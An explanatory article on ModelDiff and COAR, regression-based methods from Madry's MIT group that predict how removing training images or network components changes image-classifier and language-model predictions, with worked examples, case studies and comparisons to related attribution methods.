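# ModelDiff and COAR: predicting how training choices and model components shape predictions

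## Background: understanding a model by predicting the effect of removing things

ModelDiff and COAR are methods for explaining how machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, arrive at their predictions. Both come from Aleksander Madry's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023, introduced a method for finding how the models produced by two training procedures differ. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024), which appeared at ICML in 2024, introduced COAR ("component attribution via regression"), which estimates how much each internal part of a trained network contributes to a prediction.

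ModelDiff and COAR use the same test of understanding. Someone who understands why a classifier labelled a photograph "cat" should be able to predict what the output would have been without certain training photographs or certain parts of the network. Both methods treat this as a regression problem. They remove training examples or network parts at random, record the output each time, and fit a simple formula that predicts the output from the list of what remained.

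Madry earlier worked on adversarial robustness, the study of models that withstand inputs altered to fool them. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $1.43 million over three years for that research to improve AI safety. He also set up OpenAI's Preparedness team, which evaluates models for catastrophic risks before release, and the company moved him to a wider research role a year later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*.

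### The terms, on one classifier

Many of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. The network's task is to sort them into ten classes, including cat, dog and truck.

The *learning algorithm* is the full procedure for turning those 50,000 images into a working classifier: the network's architecture, the optimizer and its settings, any pre-training, and any data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images). A *component* is a part of the trained network that an analyst chooses to study. One COAR experiment uses a network with 2,306 components, each a convolution filter (a small grid of weights that slides across the image and responds to a local pattern). To *ablate* a component is to override it, here usually by setting its weights to zero. A *counterfactual* is the output the model would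 give if some training images or components were removed.

Both methods track an output called the *margin*. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. If a photo shows a cat, and the scores are 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and less for every other class, the margin is 1.5. A positive margin means the network's answer is right, and its size gives some idea of how far the network was from a wrong answer.

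### Datamodels

The regression on training data came first, and ModelDiff builds directly on it. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated the entire process of training a network as a black box with one input, the list of training images, and one output, the margin on a single test photo x. Write S for the full training set, S′ for a subset of it, and f(x, S′) for the margin on x after training on S′. This number varies from run to run even with the same S′, because training starts from random weights, so the aim is to predict its average. The procedure has four steps:

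1. Draw a random subset of the training set of a fixed size, for instance half.
2. Train a fresh network on that subset.
3. Record the network's margin on x.
4. Repeat many times, then fit a linear regression from subsets to margins.

The fitted formula, the *datamodel* for x, is

E[f(x, S′)] ≈ θₓ · 1_S′

Here 1_S′ is a row of zeros and ones with one entry per training image, 1 if the image is in S′ and 0 if it is not. The vector θₓ holds one weight per training image, and the product simply adds up the weights of the images that are present. (A constant term is allowed too, though the notation omits it.) The regression never uses the pixels, only the attendance list. To find the weights from the subsets S₁, S₂ and so on, one solves

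θₓ = the θ that minimises Σₖ ( f(x, Sₖ) − θ · 1_Sₖ )² + λₓ ‖θ‖₁

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, a strength λₓ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The penalty is there because a prediction on one cat photo should not depend on all 50,000 training images. Without it, Ilyas and colleagues got larger errors from 300,000 trained networks than from 10,000 with a well-chosen penalty.

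Suppose, as a toy example, that the training set has only three images: A, a cat much like the one in x; B, a less similar cat; and C, a dog with similar colouring. Training on A and B gives a margin of 3 on x, training on A and C gives 1, and training on B and C gives 0. Weights of 2 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C reproduce all three results. They also predict a margin of 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 for the untested case of training on all three images. Removing any group should lower the margin by the sum of the group's weights, so removing both cats from the full set should lower it by 3, to −1, which is a wrong answer.

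Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, each taking 17 seconds on one graphics processor. A machine with eight of these processors can train about 40,000 networks a day. Each network provides a margin for every test photo, so they could use the same 300,000 networks for all 10,000 datamodels. Including other subset sizes and a second dataset of satellite images, they trained about four million networks.

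On new random halves of the training set, the correlation between predicted and actual average margins was above 0.99. Pooling photos that differ in difficulty raises this correlation, but the linear relation also held within individual photos. A harder test removed chosen images from the full training set, which is very different from the random halves used to fit the regression. Across removals of 10 to 1,280 images, picked by several rules, predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images.

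Ilyas and colleagues also used the same weights to find fragile predictions. For each of 300 random test photos, they looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make retrained networks misclassify the photo on average. For about half the photos, removing 250 images or fewer was enough (their introduction gives the figure as under 200). For a fifth of the photos, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best competing method required removing more than 600. Retraining without the chosen images confirmed over 90% of these estimates.

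The size of the random subsets affects which influences a datamodel detects. A photo of a plane against a blue sky may have many similar images in the training set. If the subsets are large, enough of those images always remain that the margin barely changes, and each one gets almost no weight even though the group matters a lot. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, which reveals its effect. Larger subsets work better for an unusual photo whose correct label depends on two or three training images.

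### Why a linear formula works at all

Nothing about a neural network suggests that the effects of its training images should add up. Suppose A and B are near-duplicate images, and the margin is 2 when the training set includes either or both of them and 0 when it includes neither. The best linear formula for these four cases is 0.5 plus 1 for each image present, which is off by 0.5 in each case. Ilyas and colleagues admitted that they had "very little justification" for linearity and listed it as an open question.

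Later in 2022, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues offered a partial answer in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. Any function of an attendance list can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a constant and a term for each image, each pair, each triple, and so on. The terms do not overlap, so the squared error of the best linear formula is exactly the total squared weight on pairs and larger groups. The remaining question is why those groups have so little weight.

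Their explanation uses *noise stability*. Draw two random training sets whose membership is correlated, with ρ = 0 for independent draws and ρ = 1 for identical sets. Multiply the two resulting margins, average over many draws, and divide by the average squared margin. Call the result h(ρ). It is close to 1 when the two sets yield nearly the same margin, and a standard theorem then limits the error:

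(squared error of the best linear fit) / (average squared margin) ≤ (1 − h(ρ)) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.05 and h = 0.95, the error is at most about 5% of the total. High stability is plausible because two large samples from the same pool share many images, and the images they don't share are of the same kind. Saunshi and colleagues estimated the left-hand side for 1,000 test photos and got less than 0.1 for almost half of them. The fit was best for photos that the networks got confidently right or confidently wrong, and much worse for those near the boundary between classes.

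Part of that last pattern arises because the average squared margin includes the constant term, so a photo with a large, steady margin scores well whether or not the linear part explains anything. Saunshi and colleagues also measured the stability of neural networks and found it reasonable, but did not derive it from how networks learn. The account is still useful, particularly because the error can be estimated without fitting a datamodel, from a number of trained networks that does not grow with the training set. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) uses this estimate to check attributions with little computation.

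Saunshi and colleagues also explain why the margin is a better target than the probability of the right class. Suppose the probability follows an S-shaped curve as the share of relevant training images present increases. Near the top of the curve, removing one image has almost no effect, while removing many brings the probability close to zero, so adding up the effects of single removals badly understates the effect of removing the group. The log-odds changes linearly with that share, and the margin is closely related to the log-odds.

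*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data to predict how one specific model would have changed, whereas datamodels predict only the average over retrainings. Its predictor is still linear, with coefficients computed by differentiating through the whole training run. When random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 were dropped, its predictions correlated with the true results at 0.96, against 0.25 for existing approximations. So the linear form itself seems to lose little accuracy for small removals.

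Assuming that the effects of training sources simply add up causes larger errors when those sources are redundant, or useful only in combination. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, built a reasoning task in which a model must chain three relations, each available from several interchangeable groups of training data. A predictor that allows for interactions cut the error by 89% compared with a linear datamodel, though they designed the task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, allowing for interactions raised the share of variance explained from 0.579 to 0.668, a real but much smaller gain.

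### One recipe, three targets

The approach of removing things and fitting a linear formula to the effects predates datamodels. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by perturbing its input. For a photo, LIME greys out random patches, records the probability of the class each time, and fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from a small number of patches, giving more weight to versions close to the original. For text, it removes words instead. One classifier in the paper distinguished posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either topic.

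COAR applies the recipe inside the network: ablate random sets of components, record the margin, and fit one score per component.

| Method | What the analyst removes | What stays fixed | Cost of one observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Patches or words of the input | The trained model | One run of the model |
| Datamodels | Training images | The test image and the learning algorithm | Training a new network |
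| COAR | Components of the network | The test image and the other components | One run of the altered network |

"Removing" means something different for training images, image patches and model components. A training image can be left out of the training set, and the resulting network is an ordinary one. Greying out a patch of an input image replaces it with another patch, which may look unlike anything in the training data. Components have a similar problem. Shah and colleagues point out that a filter whose weights are set to zero stays in the computation and feeds unusual values to later layers, so a COAR score predicts the effect of that particular disturbance. Datamodels have the cleanest notion of removal but require by far the most computation.

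In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that research on input features, training data and model components has developed in separate communities with separate vocabularies but uses the same three techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. Their table of methods lists LIME, datamodels and COAR together under linear approximation. They expect a common view to help researchers apply ideas from one area to another, for instance by filling the table's empty cells, and to help with editing and regulating models.

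Zhang and colleagues also discuss three opposing views. The first is that the three fields have done well separately, and that comparisons within each field may be more useful than comparisons across them, because a data method competes with other ways of selecting training data and a component method competes with ways of pruning a network. Zhang and colleagues agree that comparisons within a field are valuable but argue that a common view can still open new research directions. The second is that their three techniques leave out some methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which look for interpretable features in a network's activations. They accept this but reply that the scheme covers most representative work. The third, from Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, is that different communities mean different things by their terms, for historical and cultural reasons. Zhang and colleagues consider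 this compatible with their own position.

The work of Madry's group is decent evidence for the practical half of the argument, since Shah, Ilyas and Madry took a regression that worked on training data and adapted it to model components two years later. It is weaker evidence that the scores are the same kind of thing, because a datamodel weight describes what a learning algorithm would produce on average from different data, while a COAR score describes one trained network with some of its weights set to zero.

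## ModelDiff: finding what one training method relies on and another does not

Datamodels describe learning algorithms rather than single networks, so comparing the datamodels of two algorithms can show how the algorithms differ. ModelDiff does this for any two algorithms that share a training set. It outputs a list of *distinguishing subpopulations*, groups of test images for which the two algorithms rely on different training images. An analyst then works out what the images in each group have in common.

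Accuracy alone can miss such differences. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers for ImageNet, a large standard photo collection. That work found that models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy varied a good deal in how much they relied on shape.

### What counts as a difference

Any claimed difference has to pass a test. Let F be a change to an input image, such as overlaying a spider web, and let Lᵢ(x, y) be the score that a model trained with algorithm i gives to class y on image x. Shah and colleagues call F an (ε, δ)-*distinguishing feature transformation* if, for some class y,

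average of [ L₁(F(x), y) − L₁(x, y) ] ≥ ε

average of [ L₂(F(x), y) − L₂(x, y) ] ≤ δ

The averages are over images and training runs. When ε is large and δ is small, F raises the score of class y for models trained with the first algorithm but has little effect on it for models trained with the second.

A difference between two single networks could come from their random starting weights. Averaging over hundreds of training runs for each algorithm evens out this randomness, so the remaining difference comes from the algorithm.

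The definition is loose because almost any two algorithms differ under some F. For example, F could alter the pixels imperceptibly in a pattern designed to fool only the first algorithm's models, or distort the images beyond recognition. Neither change would reveal much about what the models normally use. Shah and colleagues therefore also require that F add a feature that occurs naturally in the data and means something to a person. There is no formula for this requirement, so ModelDiff searches for groups of images rather than for F directly, and the analyst designs F.

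### From two sets of datamodels to a testable guess

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fit a datamodel for every test image under each algorithm, and divide each datamodel by its length so that all have length 1.
2. For each test image, subtract from the first algorithm's datamodel the part that points the same way as the second algorithm's. The remainder is the *residual datamodel*.
3. Run principal component analysis on the residuals. This standard technique finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Here a direction u is a list of weights, one per training image.
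4. For each direction, collect the test images whose residuals align with it most closely.
5. Compare these images with random images of the same class and guess what feature they share.
6. Build a transformation that adds this feature to any image, and measure its effect on models from both algorithms.

For vectors of length 1, the subtraction in step 2 is

residual = θ₁ − (θ₁ · θ₂) θ₂

In an example with three training images and one test image, θ₁ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and θ₂ = (1, 0, 0). The first algorithm relies on training images 1 and 3, and the second only on image 1. The product θ₁ · θ₂ is 0.6, so the shared part is (0.6, 0, 0) and the residual is (0, 0, 0.8), which contains only the first algorithm's reliance on image 3.

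This works because the third entry refers to the same training image in both vectors. The internal activations of two networks have no such common reference. ModelDiff can also handle models that have no internal activations, such as decision trees.

A nonzero entry in the residual does not always mean that the algorithm relies on that training image. Subtracting the other way round gives θ₂ − 0.6 θ₁ = (0.64, 0, −0.48), where the entry for image 3 is −0.48 even though the second algorithm ignores that image. The subtraction also removes overlap only one test image at a time, so a direction found from the residuals of spider photos might still matter to the second algorithm on photos of other animals.

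Proposition 1 in the preprint provides a check for this. Write Θ₁ and Θ₂ for the two tables of datamodels, with one row per test image. The *explained variance gap* of a direction u is

Δ(u) = ‖Θ₁u‖² − ‖Θ₂u‖²

The first term sums the squared alignment between u and the first algorithm's datamodels over all test images, and the second term does the same for the second algorithm. In the toy example, u = (0, 0, 1) gives Δ = 0.8² − 0² = 0.64.

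The proposition turns this gap into a prediction about retraining. Suppose each training image enters the training set with probability 1/2. Now shift the probability for image i to (1 + uᵢ)/2, which favours images with positive weights in u. Each test image's average margin changes by some amount, and the sum of the squared changes measures how sensitive an algorithm is to u. If the datamodels fit exactly, Δ(u) is the difference in sensitivity between the two algorithms. (With zeros and ones marking which images are present, the algebra gives a quarter of Δ(u), a constant that the preprint's proof drops. It does not affect which algorithm is more sensitive.)

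An exact linear fit is a strong assumption in general but a fairly mild one here, because the proposition concerns training sets close to random halves, where datamodels predict well. In all three case studies below, the top 100 directions explained more variance for the algorithm they came from than for the other. The guarantee covers only changes to the training data. It does not establish which visible feature, such as spider webs, the images in a group share, so step 6 is necessary.

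### Three comparisons

Shah and colleagues applied ModelDiff to data augmentation, pre-training and optimizer settings, and tested two features in each case. They measured each effect as the change in the probability that models assign to a class, averaged over all test images and 500 models per algorithm.

| Dataset and class | Change to the images | More affected models | Less affected models |
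|---|---|---|---|
| Living17, spider | Spider web at 30% opacity | With augmentation: +11 points | Without: +1 |
| Living17, salamander | Yellow polka dots at 30% opacity | With augmentation: +14 | Without: +2 |
| Waterbirds, landbird | Yellow square, 40 pixels wide | From scratch: +12 | Pre-trained: −4 |
| Waterbirds, landbird | Human face in the background | Pre-trained: up to +4 | From scratch: no significant change |
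| CIFAR-10, dog | Black-and-white patch, 6 pixels | Low noise: +14 | High noise: +9 |
| CIFAR-10, truck | Two high-contrast rectangles, 8 pixels | Low noise: +7 | High noise: +2 |

The preprint gives different numbers for several of these effects. The introduction reports that the spider web adds 15 points but gives no opacity, while a caption reports 13 points and describes the intensity only as "moderate". The numbers may differ because stronger transformations widen the gaps between the algorithms. The same algorithm shows the larger effect in every version of the numbers.

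Living17 has 17 classes of animals taken from ImageNet, with 88,400 training images. Augmenting these images with random crops and flips raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common image network, from about 81% to 89%. One direction led to photos of spiders that all had a web in the background, and another to salamanders with yellow and black spots. This suggested that training with and without augmentation led models to rely differently on webs and spots. To check, Shah and colleagues looked for training images with much more weight under one algorithm than under the other. For the spider group, these images had web-like patterns. So augmentation made the models more accurate overall but also more dependent on a background that tends to accompany spiders. Allowing smaller crops increased the effect of both features, according to the appendix text, though a caption there gives the opposite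 result.

This is the clearest of the three results because the effects on models trained without augmentation are close to zero. It is also the only one that Shah and colleagues kept in the abstract for the ICML conference programme.

Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, which show birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell land birds from water birds. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet reached 89.1% accuracy. The same network trained from scratch reached 63.6%, according to the appendix. The main text gives 63.9%, apparently a copying error, since that is the pre-trained models' accuracy on their worst group of images. Pre-training removed one shortcut, the association of yellow with land birds, and introduced another, the association of human faces with land birds. The second may come from ImageNet, where many photos include people. But the models trained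 from scratch did little better than chance, so some of their reliance on yellow may reflect how little they had learned.

The third comparison, on CIFAR-10, is between networks trained with more and less noise. An optimizer estimates each update from a small random batch of images, so large steps and small batches make training noisier. Networks with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 reached 93% accuracy, and networks with a rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024 reached 89%. The noisier setting also reduced its learning rate during training, and the other did not. The low-noise networks relied more on simple patterns, which is consistent with an earlier theory that small learning rates favour patterns that are easy to fit but generalise poorly. The dog result is the weakest of the six, because both kinds of network respond strongly to the patch and a gap of 14 to 9 satisfies the definition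 only with a generous δ.

### How much the case studies establish

Someone has to look at each group of images and name the feature, and people may see patterns that aren't there. The transformation experiments address this worry well. Adding webs moved one set of models by 11 points and the other by 1, which would not have happened if webs were irrelevant. The patch experiments are less well controlled, because Shah and colleagues do not report what a blue or grey square does to the Waterbirds models. Part of the yellow square's effect could therefore come from any bright square.

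The researchers also tried to automate naming the groups with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, with each photo near the words that describe it. From a list of about 20,000 common English words, they picked those that were much closer to the group than to the dataset as a whole. The yellow group produced words such as "yellow", "lemon" and "sulphur". The face group produced "florists", "faces" and "counselors", which would point an analyst towards people, though the analyst would still have to choose a name.

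A larger gap is the lack of a success rate. The appendix shows images for 17 directions, and the case studies test features from six of them, all successfully. Shah and colleagues do not say how many other groups had no recognisable feature, or suggested one that failed the test. The selection is also one-sided. Both Living17 features come from the search for what augmented models use and the others do not, and both CIFAR-10 features come from the search on the low-noise side. The Living17 results therefore show that augmentation can strengthen particular shortcuts, but not that it strengthens more shortcuts than it weakens.

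By comparing datamodels, ModelDiff can detect that two algorithms reach the same answer from different evidence. The much simpler method of looking at images on which their answers differ would miss this. To test ModelDiff without such images, Shah and colleagues removed every test image on which the algorithms' most common predictions differed and ran the method again. The cosine similarity between old and new directions, where 1 means identical, was at least 0.998 for the four features on Living17 and CIFAR-10, 0.977 for the yellow feature, and 0.740 for human faces. The face direction therefore depended partly on images where the answers differed.

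Shah and colleagues trained 440,000 networks for ModelDiff, with 120,000 per algorithm for Living17 and 50,000 per algorithm for each of the other datasets. They report that far fewer may be enough. On Waterbirds, datamodels from 5,000 networks had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with those from 50,000, and their ten main directions explained similar amounts of variance.

That is less reassuring for ModelDiff than for datamodels in general, because ModelDiff discards what two datamodels share and keeps the rest. Two estimates of the same datamodel with a cosine of 0.9 would leave a residual of length √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44, even though the algorithm has not changed. Principal component analysis should average out much of this error if it points in a different direction for each test image. But the check covered the main directions of the datamodels, while ModelDiff uses those of the residuals.

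### Comparing what is inside the models

Most earlier methods for comparing networks use their internal representations, the activations that an image produces in a given layer. Since unit 12 in one network need not correspond to unit 12 in another, these methods first have to align the two representations. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for combinations of units in each network that rise and fall together. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether the two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measures how well the combined network performs.

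CCA and CKA produce a single score. A score of 0.8 means that two networks are fairly similar, but it does not identify specific differences, such as whether one relies more on spider webs. Shah and colleagues also cite evidence that such scores do not always track differences in behaviour. Datamodels can also give a similarity score, which is the average cosine between the two algorithms' datamodels over all test images. By this measure, pre-training mattered more than size on Waterbirds, where a pre-trained ResNet-50 was closer to a pre-trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, than to a ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

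Recent work on language models pursues a similar aim under the name "model diffing". The name comes from software engineering, where reviewers read a "diff", a list of changes since the last version, instead of the whole program. According to the wiki entry *Model Diffing*, Anthropic's interpretability team popularised the term in its work on crosscoders, and the entry links to the ModelDiff preprint as a similar technique. A crosscoder learns one shared dictionary of features from the activations of two models. Features active in only one model are candidates for what has changed.

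Model diffing usually compares two particular models, often a model before and after fine-tuning. It requires no retraining, so it is practical for large language models, but it cannot separate the effect of a training method from random variation in one training run. ModelDiff can separate the two, and it also identifies the training images responsible for the method's effect. Neither approach needs a hypothesis in advance about what the differences are. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that this matters for safety because benchmarks written by people can test only for risks they have already thought of.

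A team at Google DeepMind built simple agents that compare the behaviour of two language models directly. The agents write their own prompts to find and confirm differences, because a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences. This partly resembles the last two steps of ModelDiff, but with an agent doing the analyst's work.

### Cheaper attribution

ModelDiff uses datamodels as a black box, so estimating them with less compute would reduce the compute ModelDiff needs. The main candidate from the same group is TRAK. It replaces the trained network with a simpler model whose output is linear in the network's weights, and computes the influence of each training image on that model. Georgiev (2023), in *Data Attribution*, reported that TRAK needs only a handful of trained networks to match methods that require thousands. For each trained network, it computes one gradient per image, or 60,000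 gradients for CIFAR-10, so a full set of test images adds little computation. Park (2024), whose doctoral thesis covers both methods, describes TRAK as a method for differentiable models, so it would not work on decision trees.

MAGIC, which predicts how one specific network would have changed, is far more accurate but poorly suited to ModelDiff because its computation grows with the number of test images. Ilyas and Engstrom put the computation for each test image at three to five times that of training the network. For one CIFAR-10 image, that is about 15 minutes on one processor, much faster than TRAK. For all 10,000 test images, it is equivalent to 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, about as much computation as Shah and colleagues used for each algorithm. The result would also describe only one network, so an analyst would have to repeat the work for several random starts and average the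 results.

MAGIC is better suited to problems with one number to predict. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on training robots by imitation, uses MAGIC to estimate how giving more weight to each recorded demonstration would change performance on a target task. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) starts from the table that MAGIC would produce for many test examples at once, which is the kind ModelDiff needs.

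Another way to reduce computation is to train smaller networks and assume that larger ones use data in the same way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this assumption on language models with ten different training sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, although the smaller models took 175 times less computation to train. For models that took 370 times less, the correlation broke down on two of six test sets, both question-answering benchmarks. Small models were sometimes informative about larger ones even when their own answers were no better than guesses.

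Khaddaj and colleagues also used TRAK on small image classifiers to predict how a large one would respond to changes in its training data. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.19 using networks 1,000 times smaller, almost as high as the 0.21 using the large network itself. Both correlations are low, partly because training is random and TRAK is approximate, so residuals from such estimates could be mostly error.

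Small and large networks could also agree overall but differ on the small part that ModelDiff isolates. In one encouraging result from the Waterbirds experiments, the features found with the larger network also held for the smaller one. Pre-trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 models both responded to human faces and not to yellow patches.

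## COAR: predicting what happens when parts of a network are switched off

ModelDiff explains models through their training data, without examining their internals. COAR predicts how a single trained network's output on a particular example changes when some of its components are switched off.

### Component modeling and component attribution

Shah and colleagues call the general task *component modeling*. For a trained network with N components and one example z, such as a test photo, f(z, C′) is the network's output on z after ablating a set of components C′. A component model for z is a function that estimates f(z, C′) from a list of N zeros and ones showing which components are intact. The function has to be much simpler than the network, because the analyst is using it to understand the network's computation.

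*Component attribution* is the linear case:

f(z, C′) ≈ b + (sum of wᵢ over the components that remain intact)

The prediction has the same form as a datamodel, with a score wᵢ for each component and a constant b. Each set of scores applies to only one example, so a filter can matter for a photo of a watch but not for a photo of a dog.

COAR estimates the scores in four steps:

1. Choose the components and a way of ablating them, such as setting their weights to zero.
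2. Ablate a random fraction α of all components at once.
3. Run the altered network on z and record the margin.
4. Repeat m times with new random sets, then fit a linear regression from the lists of intact components to the margins.

If Cₖ is the k-th random set and 1ₖ is the list with a 1 for every component outside it, the regression solves

(b, w) = the values that minimise Σₖ ( b + w · 1ₖ − f(z, Cₖ) )²

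Shah and colleagues ran COAR on three main setups. The third uses a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network and data | Components | Ablated at once | Ablated versions (m) | Versions per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10%, about 231 | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5%, about 1,136 | 100,000 | 4.4 |
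| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 weight-matrix rows | 5%, about 4,147 | 200,000 | 2.4 |

COAR needs only forward passes (runs of the network on an input), not training or gradients. Scoring all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photos still takes 50,000 passes per photo, or 500 million in total.

### Why ablate many components at once

A simpler method, *leave-one-out*, ablates each component alone and uses the drop in output as its score. (The paper has the subtraction the other way round, presumably by mistake, since that would reverse every predicted change.) Leave-one-out fails when components are redundant. For example, two components might behave like the near-duplicate training images described earlier, with an output of 2 if either is intact and 0 if both are ablated. Ablating only one doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, while a regression over all four cases again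 gives each a score of 1.

| Intact components | True output | Leave-one-out prediction | Regression prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| First only | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Second only | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The regression correctly predicts that switching off both components lowers the output by 2, although none of the outputs it predicts is exactly right. Leave-one-out predicts three outputs exactly, but it predicts no drop when both components are off.

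This example makes COAR look better than it is, because weighting the four cases equally corresponds to α = 50%, and in practice COAR ablates much less. Each component matters only when the other is missing, which happens with probability α, so its score is about 2α. At α = 5% the score is 0.1, and the regression predicts a drop of 0.2 for ablating both, when the true drop is 2. COAR therefore handles exact backups only slightly better than leave-one-out at the settings in the first table. Its advantage in real networks probably comes more from measuring components under the same conditions as the accuracy tests. A COAR score is roughly a component's average effect in a network that is already missing hundreds or thousands of other components, and the tests use networks with similar numbers missing.

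### How accurate the predictions are

To test the scores, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets of components and compared the predicted margins with the actual ones. They computed the correlation separately for each example and averaged the correlations, so differences in difficulty between photos cannot inflate the result.

On the ImageNet ResNet-50 with 5% of filters ablated, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true margins. Leave-one-out, the best of four baselines, had a correlation of 0.34. Another baseline approximates leave-one-out with gradients. The other two, neuron conductance and internal influence, adapt a gradient method designed for input features and had low correlations in all three setups.

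A correlation of 0.65 means that the scores account for about 42% (0.65 squared) of the variation in a typical photo's margin, compared with about 12% for leave-one-out. The other 58% must come from interactions between components or from errors in estimating 22,720 scores with 100,000 observations, because an ablated network gives the same output every time and so has none of the random noise that limits datamodels. Correlation is unaffected by constant errors and errors of scale, so it does not measure how often COAR correctly predicts that an ablation will flip the network's answer.

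COAR's scores predict best for ablations of about the size used to fit them. On CIFAR-10, scores fitted with 10% of components ablated had a correlation of 0.74 at that fraction, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. On ImageNet, scores fitted at 5% did better for small ablations and scores fitted at 10% did better for large ones. The ablated network must also still resemble the original. Removing 15% of components greatly reduced the accuracy of the ResNets but not of the vision transformer. Shah and colleagues chose α, the fraction of components to ablate, by checking how far accuracy fell and how closely the outputs still tracked the original ones.

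COAR also works with fewer observations. On CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the sample reduced the correlation only from about 0.70 to 0.65. On ImageNet, COAR still beat leave-one-out with a fifth of the sample. This took 20,000 passes per photo, fewer than the 22,720 that leave-one-out requires, so the advantage does not depend on using more compute. However, plain least squares has no unique solution when there are fewer observations than scores, so the fit must rely on some further constraint that is missing from the published formula.

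Shah and colleagues also tested COAR on two language models. For GPT-2, the components were 64,512 weight vectors and the data was TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic stories. They averaged the margin of the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) over each story. The correlations were 0.83, 0.85 and 0.89 when ablating 5%, 2.5% and 1% of components. For Phi-2, the components were blocks of ten weight vectors and the data was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. The correlations were 0.58, 0.66 and 0.66. The averaging may explain part of the difference, since interactions that affect one token can cancel out over a story. Phi-2 also had only 1.8 observations per score.

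### Patching, direct attribution and circuits

Much interpretability research on language models changes activations, the numbers that components pass to later layers, without changing the weights. In *activation patching*, a researcher replaces one component's activation and measures how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues describe a version with three runs: a clean run, a corrupted run, and a corrupted run with one component's clean activation restored. If restoring it brings back the right answer, the component carries relevant information. *Attribution patching* uses gradients to approximate these effects for all components at once.

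Shah and colleagues point out that their leave-one-out baseline resembles activation patching and their gradient baseline resembles attribution patching, although both baselines change weights rather than activations. COAR itself differs more from patching because it fits its scores to the effects of removing several components at once, while patching usually tests components one at a time.

A third technique, direct logit attribution, involves no intervention. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the model's final scores are close to a linear function of that total, so a researcher can calculate how much each component added directly. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) note in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that this misses a component's effects through later layers. Patching captures those indirect effects but needs a separate forward pass for every component.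 The paper proposes a way to trace both kinds of effect with one forward and one backward pass.

A component's direct contribution can differ greatly from the effect of intervening on it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared them in two reward models, networks that grade a chatbot's answers during its training. Across 64 components, the rank correlation between the size of a component's direct contribution and its patching effect averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. When the first model judged helpfulness, the last three feed-forward layers made the largest direct contributions, but patching the earliest layers changed the grade most.

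Nadaf calls the direct contributions "attribution", but they come from an unmodified run of the model, whereas COAR's attributions are coefficients fitted to the results of interventions and tested on further interventions. The study is therefore not evidence against COAR, and it gives some support to COAR's approach. The study is small, with only three pairs of answers per model and each correlation based on a single pair.

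Scores computed without intervention can do much better. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) estimates how strongly each component influences later ones, then checks the estimates by blocking that influence and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Among components in the same layer, the estimates and the measured effects had correlations of 0.72 to 0.96, in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These scores include influence on later components, which direct attribution leaves out. Comparing components within a layer also avoids the contrast between early and late layers, which accounts for much of Nadaf's result.

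Researchers who study *circuits* start from a named behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name, and look for the set of components that produces it. COAR doesn't need a named behaviour and covers every component, but it doesn't explain what any of them computes. A high score shows that a filter supports the answer "watch", but not whether the filter detects round shapes, digits or metal.

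### What an ablation does to the rest of the network

Zeroing weights feeds unusual values to later layers, so a component's score could reflect the damage those values do more than the component's normal role. Shah and colleagues also tested a milder ablation, which halves a component's activations. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablation fractions from 1% to 40%. The scores were similar to those from zeroing and could predict the effects of zeroing. Both methods push activations towards zero, so it remains unclear whether replacing activations with their average, or with values from another image, would produce similar scores.

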